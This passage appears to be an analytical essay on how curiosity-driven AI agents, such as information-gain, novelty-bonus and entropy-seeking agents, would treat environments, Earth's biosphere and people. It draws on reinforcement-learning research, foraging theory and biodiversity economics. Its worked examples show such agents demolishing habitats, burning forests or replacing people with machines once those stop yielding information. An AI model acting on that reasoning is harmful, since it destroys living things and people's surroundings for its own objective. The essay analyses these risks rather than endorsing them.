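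A world might also keep producing new things, but whether an information-gain agent would benefit depends on what its hypotheses are about. Suppose new species of beetle keep evolving, partly by chance. If the agent's hypotheses cover only the laws of mutation and selection, then once it knows those laws it learns nothing from a new beetle, just as it would learn nothing from another flip of a coin it knows to be fair. It can learn from every new beetle if its hypotheses cover which species exist and how each one lives. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* proposes that designers specify a *learning target* to tell an agent which information to seek. The choice of target would determine whether the agent treated evolution as an endless source of information or as noise.

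### What each agent does at the end

In the maze with the narrow set of hypotheses, the information-gain agent had learned all it could as soon as it found the dispenser. It then wandered at random, because every action had the same expected reward, zero, and the program broke ties by chance.

An agent in this state has no reason left to protect a forest or to destroy one. If the agent is powerful and picks its actions at random, the forest is still at risk, because irreversible damage accumulates. If one random action in a thousand would destroy the forest, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand steps and less than a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand. A designer could protect the forest from the agent by making the agent stand still whenever its options are tied. That safety would come from the tie-breaking rule, because the objective gives the tied options equal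 value.

Exact ties may also be rare. *AIXIjs* notes that some hypotheses can never be ruled out, such as the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. If Tuesday passes and the emeralds stay green, the agent still can't rule out a change after the following Tuesday. An agent that gave a small probability to each future date would gain a tiny amount of information every time it looked at an emerald. The total is finite if the prior entropy is finite, but the individual gains might never reach exactly zero.

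A purely curious agent has no other goal to weigh against information, so even a tiny amount can decide what it does. It would watch emeralds for a billionth of a bit if everything else offered zero bits, and it could grind up the last emerald for the same amount. Inq, by contrast, becomes less likely to explore as the expected information shrinks, so it spends more and more of its time on its task.

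An agent with a count bonus never completely runs out of reward, so it keeps revisiting familiar states. Suppose it divides its time equally among 100 states and earns $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the $N$th visit to each. After 10,000 steps, its next reward is about 0.1 and it has collected about 1,860 points. After a million steps, its next reward is about 0.01 and it has collected nearly 20,000. The agent also has a reason to change familiar surroundings. If burning a forest creates a state it has never visited, it earns a full point for visiting the ashes, whereas by then another visit to the forest would earn it about a hundredth of a point.

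An agent that maximises the entropy of its state visits has no final stage. It keeps moving between states, spending time in ruined ones too. Suppose a valley has four states while it is green and four more once it has burnt, and that nothing can restore it. An agent that never burns the valley can get at most 2 bits of entropy. An agent with a fixed lifespan can get 3 bits by spending the first half of its life in the green valley, burning it, and spending the second half among the ruins. For an agent with an endless future, any finite period in the green valley would be a negligible share of its life, so it would keep the valley green if the green valley offered more states than the burnt one.

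An entropy-seeking agent will keep flipping a coin forever, because each flip remains unpredictable. In the maze used by Aslanides and colleagues, entropy-seeking agents with the narrow set of hypotheses stayed at the dispenser, which gives a reward three times in four and so supplies about 0.81 bits of entropy per step. Compression progress is more like information gain, since an agent can compress a given history only so far.

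### Traps and demolition

*AIXIjs* describes a *trap* as a state with very low reward that the agent can never leave. For an information-gain agent, a sealed and empty cave would be a trap, because the agent could learn almost nothing more once inside. Orseau and colleagues prove that this agent avoids inescapable traps, which fits the way it plans. It adds up the information it expects to gain over its future, and it would expect to gain almost none in the cave.

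What the result protects is the agent's own future learning. If the agent drains a lake that it has finished studying, every fish in it dies, but the agent is still free to go elsewhere and learn, so the lake was no trap. The same holds if the agent floods a town. The only harm to others that counts is harm that costs the agent information it could still have gained from them. Even the agent's care for itself weakens as it learns, since an agent with nothing left to discover outside the cave loses nothing by going in. (Other exploring agents do not have even this protection. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that, under an assumption about the environment, agents that explore enough to guarantee eventual optimal performance everywhere end up destroyed or incapacitated.)

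An illustration with invented numbers shows how an information-gain agent might treat a place it can still learn from. Suppose there are four habitats. The agent can study one per step, and each yields 3 bits. It can also carry out a demolition experiment, which takes one step, yields 5 bits and levels all the habitats, so that it can no longer study any it has not yet reached. If the agent studies everything and then demolishes, its discounted total is

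$$3 + 3\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + 3\gamma^3 + 5\gamma^4$$

If the agent demolishes first, its total is 5. The table compares these two plans with a third, in which the agent studies all four habitats and never demolishes them.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Demolish first | Study all four, then demolish | Study all four, never demolish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 13.60 | 10.32 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 4.87 |
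| 0.3 | 5 | 4.29 | 4.25 |

The best plan is to study every habitat before the demolition if $\gamma > 0.4$, and to demolish at once if $\gamma < 0.4$. Studying a habitat first yields 3 bits now and $5\gamma$ bits from the demolition a step later, compared with 5 bits from demolishing at once, so waiting is better when $3 + 5\gamma > 5$. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of habitats, because the agent faces the same choice before studying each one. Even a patient agent demolishes the habitats once it has studied them all, because leaving them intact would then yield 0 bits and demolishing them would yield 5.

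An agent would still demolish the habitats without a discount factor. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines knowledge-seeking agents that add up everything they learn before a fixed final step. With five steps, such an agent would study the habitats for four and demolish them on the fifth, learning 17 bits in total.

A renewable supply of information could postpone the demolition, just as the prospect of endless study kept a patient agent from burning its forest. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a supply above 0.05 bits per step would be enough. But if the total amount to learn is finite, the yield must eventually fall too low to justify waiting, and the agent will then go ahead with the demolition.

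This conclusion depends on the demolition always being worth 5 bits, which is a generous estimate. By studying the habitats, the agent might also learn how they would collapse. If it could fully predict the result, it would learn nothing from the experiment and have no reason to carry it out. The ideal agent of Orseau and colleagues could make that prediction, and a real one might predict part of the result by testing small samples or running simulations. So the case for demolition is strongest when destroying something is the only way to find out what happens.

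### Variety as an end in itself

Some agents run out of reward because their reward depends on what they have already seen or learned. An agent that seeks variety in its own behaviour need not run out. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes that seeking such variety explains why animals and other agents behave as they do. Its *maximum occupancy principle* holds that an agent's goal is to follow as many different paths of actions and states as it can. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* explains that the principle treats rewards as a means of staying alive to explore, which reverses the usual view that curiosity evolved because it helps animals to get rewards.

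The agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big[ \alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t) \Big]$$

where $H(A \mid s_t)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state $s_t$, and $H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the entropy of what happens next. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure that meets a short list of conditions, among them that rarer moves count for more and that the score for a path is the sum of the scores for its steps.

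In this framework, death is a state in which only one action is ever available. It offers no variety, so its value is zero. An agent that can always choose freely among nine actions gets about 3.2 bits per step from its choices alone, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a discounted total of about 317 bits. The agent therefore avoids death without any separate reward for survival. It also looks for food, because running out of energy would leave it unable to move.

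Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an agent in a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner. The agent lost a unit of energy at every step. It visited all the rooms and, unless there was too little food, every location in them. When its energy was low, it stopped varying its behaviour and went straight to the food. They compared it with an agent that was rewarded for food and sometimes acted at random, with the amount of randomness set so that the two survived equally well. This second agent spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent, which always moved at random, died before it had seen much of the grid.

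In another experiment, a simulated mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. The mouse learned to lure the cat round an obstacle and then run for the food. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise about 90 per cent of the time. Under the same principle, a simulated four-legged robot with a much larger range of movements learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward for doing so. In all these cases, the agent continued to vary its behaviour after it had learned its surroundings.

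The experiment most relevant to how such an agent would treat other living things paired it with a pet that moved at random. The agent could pull a lever to open or close a fence that confined the pet. When only variety in the agent's own actions counted ($\beta = 0$), the fence was open about half the time. When variety in what happened next counted equally ($\beta = 1$), the agent left it open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gave up some variety in its own actions to give the pet more freedom.

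The pet's location was part of the agent's state, so a roaming pet made the next state less predictable and raised the agent's score. "Altruism" overstates this behaviour, because a ball bouncing at random would have had the same effect, and whether the pet was hungry or in pain made no difference. The term that led the agent to open the fence also attracts it to noise. In a version of the four-room grid, one room moved the agent at random regardless of its actions, and a larger $\beta$ drew the agent to that room more strongly. Far-sighted agents spent less time there because they could not reliably get food in it. An agent whose energy supply did not depend on where it went would lack that reason to leave.

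The evidence for the principle also comes mostly from small worlds whose rules the agent already knew, so that the team could calculate the best behaviour exactly. The robot did have to learn, but its score in the main test counted only its own actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still needs a fuller account of learning.

An agent built on this principle would judge a planet by how many different things it could do there and how long it could keep doing them. It would have reason to protect a biosphere it needed for energy. If it ran on sunlight, the biosphere would matter only for the variety it added, and the agent might get as much variety from machines.

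## When a learner moves on to other environments

An information-gain agent may be able to learn faster in a new environment long before it has learned everything about its current one. Whether it benefits from moving depends on how quickly its learning slows where it is and on how much time and resources the move takes.

### Splitting a hundred observations

A small model shows how fast the yield can fall. Its numbers are an illustration and describe no real planet. Each environment has a single unknown number, say its average temperature, which the agent can measure only with some error. The agent's initial uncertainty about the number is a bell curve with a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of spread), and the error of each measurement also has a variance of 1. After $m$ measurements, the variance of the agent's belief has fallen from 1 to $1/(1+m)$. The entropy of a bell curve falls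 by half a bit every time its variance halves, so the agent has gained

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+m)\ \text{bits}$$

The first measurement yields 0.5 bits, the tenth about 0.07 and the hundredth about 0.007. The thermometer is still just as accurate, but the more readings the agent has, the less a new one can change its estimate.

Suppose the agent can make 100 observations in all, and the temperature of one environment gives no clue to the temperature of another. If travel is free, the agent does best by never measuring anything twice:

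| Environments visited | Observations in each | Total information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 10 | 17.3 bits |
| 100 | 1 | 50 bits |

Spreading out is fifteen times as rewarding as staying because the other environments are unfamiliar, even though none is richer than the first. The agent ends up knowing a hundred temperatures rather imprecisely, but it is rewarded for bits of information regardless of which environment they come from.

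Now suppose that each move takes as long as 4 observations, and that the agent starts in its first environment. Visiting $n$ environments leaves time for $100 - 4(n-1)$ observations. The best plan is to visit 13 environments and make 4 observations in each, which yields 15.1 bits and takes 48 steps of travel. Staying in one environment yields more only if a single move takes longer than about 82 observations. If a move takes as long as 82, an agent that visits a second environment can make 9 observations in each, which together yield 3.32 bits, compared with 3.33 for staying in the first.

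### How quickly a system runs dry

Real systems have more than one unknown. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) worked out how much a long record of a system can reveal about its future, which they call *predictive information*. When a fixed set of unknown numbers governs the system, predictive information equals what the record reveals about those numbers, the same information an information-gain agent collects. The paper finds that predictive information grows in one of three ways as the number of observations, $N$, increases.

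It may stay finite. A perfectly periodic system has nothing more to teach once the observer knows where in the cycle it is. It may grow as a logarithm, which happens when the system has a fixed number $K$ of unknowns. The total is then about

$$\frac{K}{2}\log_2 N\ \text{bits}$$

and the temperature example is the case $K = 1$. Or it may grow as a power of $N$, such as $\sqrt{N}$. This happens when no fixed list of numbers describes the system, so that a longer record keeps revealing finer detail.

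The difference is large in the long run. Increasing the number of observations $N$ from 100 to a million raises $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ from 3.3 bits to 10, but it multiplies $\sqrt{N}$ by a hundred.

Bialek and colleagues found all three patterns in simulated chains of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. In one chain, only neighbours affected each other, always with the same strength, and an observer gained nothing from studying longer stretches. In another, the strength changed at random every 400,000 magnets, so an observer could learn the local value, and the information grew as a logarithm. In the third, distant magnets also affected each other, with many different strengths to learn, and the information grew as a power law. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* reports the same power-law behaviour in English text, where it first appeared in Claude Shannon's experiment on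 how well readers can predict text.

Even in the power-law case, the yield per observation falls. Bialek and colleagues show that predictive information can never grow in proportion to observing time, so a shrinking share of what the observer records helps with prediction. They call this a law of diminishing returns, and add in a footnote that a senior colleague took it as an argument for changing fields before becoming too expert. The calculation assumes an endless future, so the result doesn't depend on the observer having a short life. If the prior has finite entropy, total predictive information has a ceiling, and neither logarithmic nor power-law growth could continue forever. The calculation also assumes that the rules of the system never change and that the observer only watches. An agent that can choose its experiments might learn faster.

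### The rule for leaving

Ecologists have studied the same problem with food in place of information. A bird in a berry bush finds fewer and fewer berries, and at some point it does better to fly to another bush, even though flying takes time. In 1976 Eric Charnov proposed the *marginal value theorem*, which holds that the bird should leave when its rate of gain in the bush falls to the average rate for the whole habitat. For a habitat of identical patches, Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, write the rule as

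$$F'(t^*) = \frac{F(t^*)}{T + t^*}$$

where $F(t)$ is the total gain after a time $t$ in a patch, $T$ is the travel time, and $t^*$ is the best time to leave. The left side is the rate of gain at the moment of leaving. The right side is the average rate over a complete cycle of travelling and feeding.

Applying the rule to the temperature example gives the same answer as comparing the plans one by one. With a travel time of 4, an agent that takes 4 observations in each environment averages about 0.145 bits per step. The fourth observation yields 0.16 bits, above that average, and the fifth would yield 0.13, below it, so the agent leaves after the fourth.

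Researchers already apply the theorem to information. *Attentive monitoring of multiple video streams driven by a Bayesian foraging strategy* (2014) uses it as a starting point for deciding when a system should switch between video streams, and *Information Farming* (2026) describes how the theorem predicts when people give up on a website.

If every environment became twice as informative, both sides of the equation would double and the best length of stay would not change. But Calcagno and colleagues prove that if only one kind of patch improves, the best stay in every other kind gets shorter. How long a curious agent should study Earth therefore depends on what it could learn elsewhere as well as on Earth itself. The theorem also allows for patches so poor that a forager should leave them as soon as it enters. A thousand barren moons might all be patches of this kind, and then their number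 would give the agent no reason to travel.

The rule only works if the gains from a patch eventually level off. An environment that kept yielding information at a steady high rate would give the agent no reason to leave. *Attentive monitoring of multiple video streams* also notes that the theorem assumes a forager who already knows what all the patches contain. A curious AI would at first have to guess what they contain, and this would be part of what it wanted to learn.

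The best length of stay depends strongly on how fast the yield tails off. If the gain in every environment grows as $N^\alpha$, the equation gives a stay of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the journey, which is equal to the journey when $\alpha = 0.5$ and nine times as long when $\alpha = 0.9$. If each environment has one unknown number, the best stay for a journey of a million steps is only about 96,000 steps.

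The contrast is even sharper when there is one rich system among many poor ones. In the temperature example, the environments offer a travelling agent 0.145 bits per step. Suppose there is also a single system that yields $N^\alpha$ bits from $N$ observations. Whether $\alpha$ is 0.5 or 0.9, this system belongs to the power-law class and has diminishing returns, but the agent should make about 12 observations of it in the first case and about 84 million in the second.

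### When moving on gains little

In the temperature example, spreading out yielded so much information because each environment had its own unknown temperature, unrelated to the others. If all the environments had the same temperature, 100 observations would yield 3.3 bits wherever the agent made them, and any steps used for travel would be wasted.

In *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026) reach the same conclusion using a mathematical model of an animal that does not yet know its habitat. If all patches supply food at the same unknown rate and never run down, an animal that wants only to learn that rate should stay in one patch indefinitely.

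Most cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose the temperatures are closely related, so that nine tenths of the agent's initial uncertainty about each one comes from a factor common to all. If each move takes the place of 4 observations, the best plan is now to visit 8 environments and make 9 observations in each, for a total of 6.3 bits. The agent makes fewer stops, stays longer at each, and gains less than half as much information as when the temperatures were unrelated. Planets also have much in common. The same physics and chemistry hold on Mars as on Earth, so an agent that has learned them on Earth has less left to learn on Mars, and counting planets overstates the number of separate things to discover.

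Some questions, however, can only be answered by visiting many environments. In Kilpatrick and El Hady's model, an animal that wants to know what fraction of patches are rich has to visit many of them. Extra time in any one patch barely helps, so the animal should leave even a rich patch early. Similarly, an agent could not learn how common oceans are by studying the Pacific and would have to examine many planets.

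Whether the agent leaves can also depend on how its designer measures learning. Kilpatrick and El Hady consider an animal foraging in identical patches that run down, so that each item it eats makes the next one slower to find. The slowdown reveals how much the patch held to begin with, and in the richest patches they compare, it lets the animal learn almost three times as fast. If the animal wants its uncertainty to fall as fast as possible on average, it should never leave, because it gains evidence even by waiting in an empty patch but none while travelling. If it wants to reach a set level of accuracy as soon as possible, it should eat almost the entire patch and then leave.

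Discounting also gives an agent less reason to travel. At a discount factor of 0.99, a journey of 1,000 steps multiplies the value of everything at the destination by about 0.00004, so the agent would stay on Earth even if it could learn far more on Mars.

An AI that sends out copies of itself loses no observations at home, so exploring a new environment requires only the matter and energy that go into a probe. The marginal value theorem would still apply to how it divided its instruments and computing power among places, so Earth might receive a shrinking share.

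A single environment can also provide as much information as many. If the first environment had a hundred unrelated unknowns and the agent could measure a different one at each step, it would gain 50 bits there, as much as from a hundred environments with one unknown each. For an information-gain agent, then, variety within an environment is as good as variety between environments, and it doesn't require moving.

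A place that changes has a similar advantage. Suppose the temperature of the first environment jumps to a new, unrelated value after every fourth observation. An agent that stays there for 100 observations gains 29 bits about 25 successive values, almost twice the 15.1 bits it would gain from the best travelling plan. As with the newly evolved beetles, this holds only if the agent's hypotheses cover each new value.

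Moving on doesn't have to be permanent. An agent that left after 4 observations could still gain 0.13 bits from a fifth. Once it had made the most informative observations in the other environments it could reach, the first environment, if it still existed, would be worth revisiting.

### Novelty bonuses when the map changes

Experiments with learning programs show how variety affects agents that seek novelty. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared two exploration bonuses. The *lifetime* count bonus, which the paper calls global, never resets. The *per-episode* bonus rewards only the first visit to a state in the current run.

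Their main test was a game in which the agent has to cross a series of rooms with walls of lava. It scores only if it reaches the goal, and the run ends if it touches a wall. Without any bonus, agents scored close to 0. For both bonuses, a state was the agent's position on the map. The team varied how many different maps the agent might meet in training, with one chosen at random for each run, and averaged the scores over five repetitions:

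| Different maps | Lifetime bonus | Per-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifetime bonus failed because it treated the top-left corner of every map as the same place. By the time the agent reached a new map, it had used up the bonus for most positions, even though the rooms and the goal were in different places. The per-episode bonus reset at the start of each episode.

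Other tests reversed the result. On a single fixed map with many corridors, agents scored 0.96 with the lifetime bonus and 0.10 with the per-episode bonus. The per-episode bonus rewards every corridor equally, so the agent has no reason to try a different one in the next run. The lifetime bonus for a dead end gradually shrinks with repeated visits, so the agent moves on.

How a state was described mattered as much as the agent's memory. The game's text messages, such as the one announcing that a door has opened, mean the same thing on every map. When Henaff and colleagues counted these messages, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 in the lava rooms with unlimited maps, compared with 0.59 for the per-episode bonus. Multiplying the two bonuses gave scores between 0.83 and 0.99 in all four settings the team tried.

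The pattern also held when the agents received images instead of coordinates. In realistic simulated houses, which differ from run to run, a per-episode bonus did well and lifetime bonuses did poorly. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which is the same every time, the lifetime bonus did better. The combined bonus nearly matched the better of the two in the Atari game but fell short of it in the houses.

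These experiments show that a new environment yields a novelty bonus only if it registers as new. An AI with a lifetime bonus that classed every rocky plain as one state would gain almost nothing from its second planet, whereas an AI whose bonus reset on each arrival would find every planet new. The results do not show that novelty-seekers prefer varied environments, because the program assigned the maps and no agent could choose between staying on one and moving to another. The corridors come closest to such a choice, and there the agent did move on once the old place stopped yielding reward.

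### Algorithms that build environments for learners

Some researchers give their learners an endless supply of new environments. *Enhanced POET* (2020) justifies this on the grounds that once an algorithm has solved a task, there is "nothing to gain by running it longer in that domain", which is close to the argument from diminishing returns.

The original *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. The algorithm starts with flat ground and creates new courses by altering old ones, adding gaps, stumps and rough terrain. It keeps a new course if the walkers seem likely to master it, or at least get better at it, with further training. Each course has its own walker. From time to time, the algorithm tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker with any that does better there.

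POET produced walkers that solved courses Wang and colleagues could not solve by training on those courses from scratch. Training on a series of increasingly difficult courses that led directly towards the target did not work either. Transferring walkers between courses proved essential, and Wang and colleagues stress that nobody could have known in advance which course would provide the missing skill. This gives an agent a reason to seek variety besides diminishing returns, because it may need to learn something elsewhere to make progress where it started.

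Later systems use language models to invent environments. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes methods that generate environments at random from methods that adapt them to the learner's progress, and takes the adaptive approach. It describes OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system in which a language model writes the code for both the environment and its reward, with the aim of keeping each new task interesting and learnable. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), an evolving coding agent builds environments for learners with simulated bodies.

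The idea has also spread to agents that work entirely in software. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites POET alongside *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators for Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025). *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer through typed commands, and says that future results will include a model that both builds the environments and learns from them.

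This work is good evidence that varied environments help to train capable agents, but much weaker evidence about what a curious agent would choose. In POET, the researchers wrote the rule that decides which courses exist, and the walkers learn only to walk. A designer who wants a robust robot has a reason to vary its surroundings, whatever the robot's own objective. The environments also differ from planets because a computer can easily create, copy and delete them, without travelling or harming anything that lives there.

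If anything, these algorithms suggest that a novelty-seeking AI could find variety without going to other planets, since a computer could generate new worlds for as long as it had power and memory. It is less clear whether this would satisfy an information-gain agent. As with the delusion box, an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a program it wrote itself. A real machine could learn a great deal from its own simulations, but only about the consequences of the rules it had put into them. It would still need observations of Europa, Jupiter's ice-covered moon, to find out which rules hold there.

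## How much a living biosphere has to offer a learner

Earth's biosphere is the obvious candidate for a system rich enough to hold a curious agent's attention for a long time. Its richness depends on what one counts, and the simplest count, the total amount of DNA, is a poor guide to how much there is to learn.

### Counting DNA

Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, put the DNA in all living things at $5.3 \times 10^{37}$ base pairs, or letters of genetic text, give or take $3.6 \times 10^{37}$. They multiplied the number of cells in each major group of living things by an average genome size. Bacteria and other cells without a nucleus, for example, number about $5 \times 10^{30}$ and have about 3.2 million base pairs each. Plants hold about two thirds of the total and animals less than 1 per cent. With four possible letters, a base pair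 carries at most 2 bits, so the total is about $10^{38}$ bits. Storing it would have taken about $10^{21}$ of the most powerful supercomputers of the time.

This total counts every base pair as separate information, as Landenmark and colleagues acknowledge, but most of it is copies. The cells of an oak all carry nearly the same genome, so a botanist who has sequenced one leaf learns very little by sequencing another. Suppose there are 10 million species, each with a billion base pairs that it shares with no other species. Together, one copy of each genome would contain $2 \times 10^{16}$ bits, or about one part in $5 \times 10^{21}$ of the total. The species count and genome size are invented, and differences between individuals would add some information, but no plausible change to these figures would bring the two totals close.

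Landenmark and colleagues give two reasons for counting the copies anyway. Even clones interact with different neighbours, so each adds to the information the biosphere processes. And most species die out if their numbers fall below some minimum, so the copies help preserve the information. The need for a minimum population gives a learner a reason to keep a pack of wolves rather than a single wolf for as long as it needs living wolves, but not to keep every wolf.

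### Randomness and logical depth

Copying data adds little to its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the shortest-program length $K$ in Inq's prior. A second copy of a genome adds only the few bits needed for an instruction to print it again. A million zeros and the first million digits of pi also have very short programs, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the full list of results.

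Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, so the physicist Charles Bennett treats it as a measure of randomness. In *Complexity in the Universe* (1994), he explains that a genome has less of it than a random string of the same length, because a genome has to build an organism that works. Some of the genome's complexity comes from "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone another way. An agent that ranked objects by Kolmogorov complexity would prefer a disk full of static to a disk full of genomes, much as the entropy-seeking agents preferred noise.

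Bennett also considers the information that distant parts of an object share. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal share at least about a hundred million bits because they carry the same genome. But smashing a pane of glass also creates a lot of shared information, because the broken edges match, even though the fragments are not highly organised.

He prefers a measure called *logical depth*, roughly the number of computing steps in the most plausible history of an object. Imagine a computer running randomly chosen programs. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that it ever produces the object $x$, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. The object is $t$ steps deep, with $b$ bits of confidence, if

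$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}$$

With $b = 10$, fast programs account for less than a thousandth of the probability of producing the object. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A list of coin tosses is shallow too, because the computer can copy it out. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain without a long evolution. A rock may be older than the fossil and still be shallow, if a computer could quickly work out the result of its uneventful history.

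Life therefore has more logical depth than either random noise or bare rock, but an agent that valued only depth would have little reason to keep much life. It could save a single leaf and destroy the rest of the forest. Bennett notes that one bacterium is only slightly less complex than the bottle full of descendants it can produce. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, adds that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the long history behind it.

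An agent seeking logical depth might be able to replace the whole biosphere with machines and lose little depth. Bennett's 1994 paper describes a beer-can pull-tab he found on the ground. The tab is so unlikely to exist without a civilisation to make it that it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilisation. By the same reasoning, a planet covered in computers would be deep, because computers are also products of a long evolution.

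Depth also differs from what an information-gain agent collects. If the box with the hidden seed uses a fast rule, its digits are shallow, because a short program can produce them quickly, but they are still very hard to learn. A fossil remains deep even after a palaeontologist has learned all they can from it.

### The stock and the flow

A biosphere offers a learner many things that already exist and a continuing supply of new ones. DNA is only part of what already exists. In the discussion printed with Bennett's 1994 paper, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann pointed out that a large amount of partly random information enters as a human being develops, making a person far more individual than DNA alone would. A learner could also study what animals have learned, which species live together, and human languages, tools and books.

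Evolution adds genetic variety slowly compared with the amount that already exists. If today's variety built up over roughly 4 billion years, the average year added one part in 4 billion. With the invented figures above, that is 5 million bits a year, or less than a megabyte. This average is crude because it leaves out everything that evolved and then died out.

Mutations arrive much faster, but most make no difference to how an animal lives. Suppose an animal with 3 billion base pairs passes on 60 new mutations to each of its young. Recording where they are and what they changed takes a little under 2,000 bits per birth, so a million births supply nearly 2 billion bits. As with the newly evolved beetles, an information-gain agent would learn from these mutations only if its hypotheses covered them.

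Landenmark and colleagues calculate only one rate, that of transcription, the process by which a cell copies a gene in order to use it. If every cell transcribed all its DNA at once, at 30 bases per second, the biosphere would process about $10^{39}$ bases per second. The true figure must be much lower, because even in a growing culture of the gut bacterium *E. coli* only about a quarter of the genes are active at a time. Transcription also only copies existing DNA, so its rate doesn't measure how fast life produces new genetic information.

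Ecology and culture can produce new things to learn much faster than evolution can. A drought can rearrange a grassland in one summer, and a person can write a song in an afternoon. A learner that had studied everything already there and wanted more would therefore have a stronger reason to keep people than beetles. But machines can also have cultures, and an AI might find copies of itself quicker to produce and easier to question than people.

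### What one more species adds

Economists have studied the closely related problem of how to spend a limited budget on preserving things that partly duplicate one another. One of them, Martin Weitzman, treated species as libraries and genes as books. Suppose library A has 100 books, library B has 100 books, including 90 that are also in A, and library C has 100 that neither of the others has. Losing B would eliminate 10 titles, while losing C would eliminate 100.

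Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, defines the diversity $V$ of a set $S$ by

$$V(S) = \max_{i \in S}\big\{ V(S \setminus i) + d(i, S \setminus i) \big\}$$

where $S \setminus i$ is the set without member $i$, and $d$ is the distance from $i$ to its closest relative in the rest of the set. In the example, library A alone scores 100, A and B together 110, and all three 210. For species, the total is roughly the combined length of the branches on their family tree.

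Weitzman applied the formula to the world's fifteen species of crane. He took genetic distances from DNA experiments and asked crane experts for their best guesses of each species' chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years. In the table, *marginal diversity* is the expected diversity gained from a small, fixed cut in that chance, and *conservation potential* is the gain from making the species completely safe. Each column adds up to 100 over all fifteen species.

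| Crane | Chance of extinction | Marginal diversity | Conservation potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandhill | 1% | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Grey crowned | 6% | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Black crowned | 19% | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Whooping | 35% | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Siberian | 35% | 10.3 | 24.6 |

The sandhill crane is the safest of the fifteen crane species, yet a small improvement in its chances of survival is worth more than twice as much as the same improvement for the whooping crane. The sandhill has no close relatives, while the whooping crane has four, one of them very secure. The two crowned cranes are closely related to each other but only distantly to the rest. Moving one percentage point of survival probability from the endangered black crowned crane to the safer grey one lowers the chance of losing both from 1.14 to 1.00 per cent. It lowers the chance of keeping both by the same amount, but the move is still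 worthwhile because losing both would end a lineage. Weitzman adds that this holds only if the two improvements cost the same. If it is cheaper to help a species in greater danger, conservation potential is the better guide, and the Siberian crane comes first by a wide margin.

Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, generalises this to a Noah whose ark is too small for everyone. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains the main result, which is that the best policy is always extreme. Noah should give a favoured group the most protection available and leave the rest with the least. Suppose that libraries A and B have survival chances of 0.99 and 0.01, and that he can raise either by 0.01 at the same cost. Helping A saves 0.99 books on average and helping B only 0.11, because the 90 shared books will probably survive in A anyway. (The result depends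 on costs being linear.) As a practical rule, Noah can rank each species by

$$R = (D + U)\,\frac{\Delta P}{C}$$

where $D$ is its distinctiveness, $U$ its usefulness or appeal apart from that, $\Delta P$ the improvement in its chance of survival, and $C$ the cost.

A purely curious agent with limited resources might follow a similar rule, but without the $U$ term for qualities such as a panda's charm. The outcome for humans would depend on how the agent measured $D$. Humans are unremarkable by genetic distance, because chimpanzees are so close to them, but they would probably rank first by distance in behaviour. Weitzman says his method would work with such a measure if somebody could quantify it. The analogy is limited because Noah wants the libraries to survive, whereas an information-gain agent wants to read them and has no further use for a book it has read and remembered.

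### Searching for a cure

Many drugs come from wild plants and microbes, which once made pharmaceutical companies seem like natural protectors of rainforests. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated the most a company should pay to save one more species as a source of drugs. The amount was modest even on favourable assumptions, and small changes to those assumptions made it drastically lower.

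The reason is redundancy. Suppose each species has a probability $p$ of containing a cure worth $R$, and there are already $N$ species to test. One more species matters only if all the others fail and it succeeds, so, ignoring the cost of testing, it is worth

$$p\,(1-p)^N R$$

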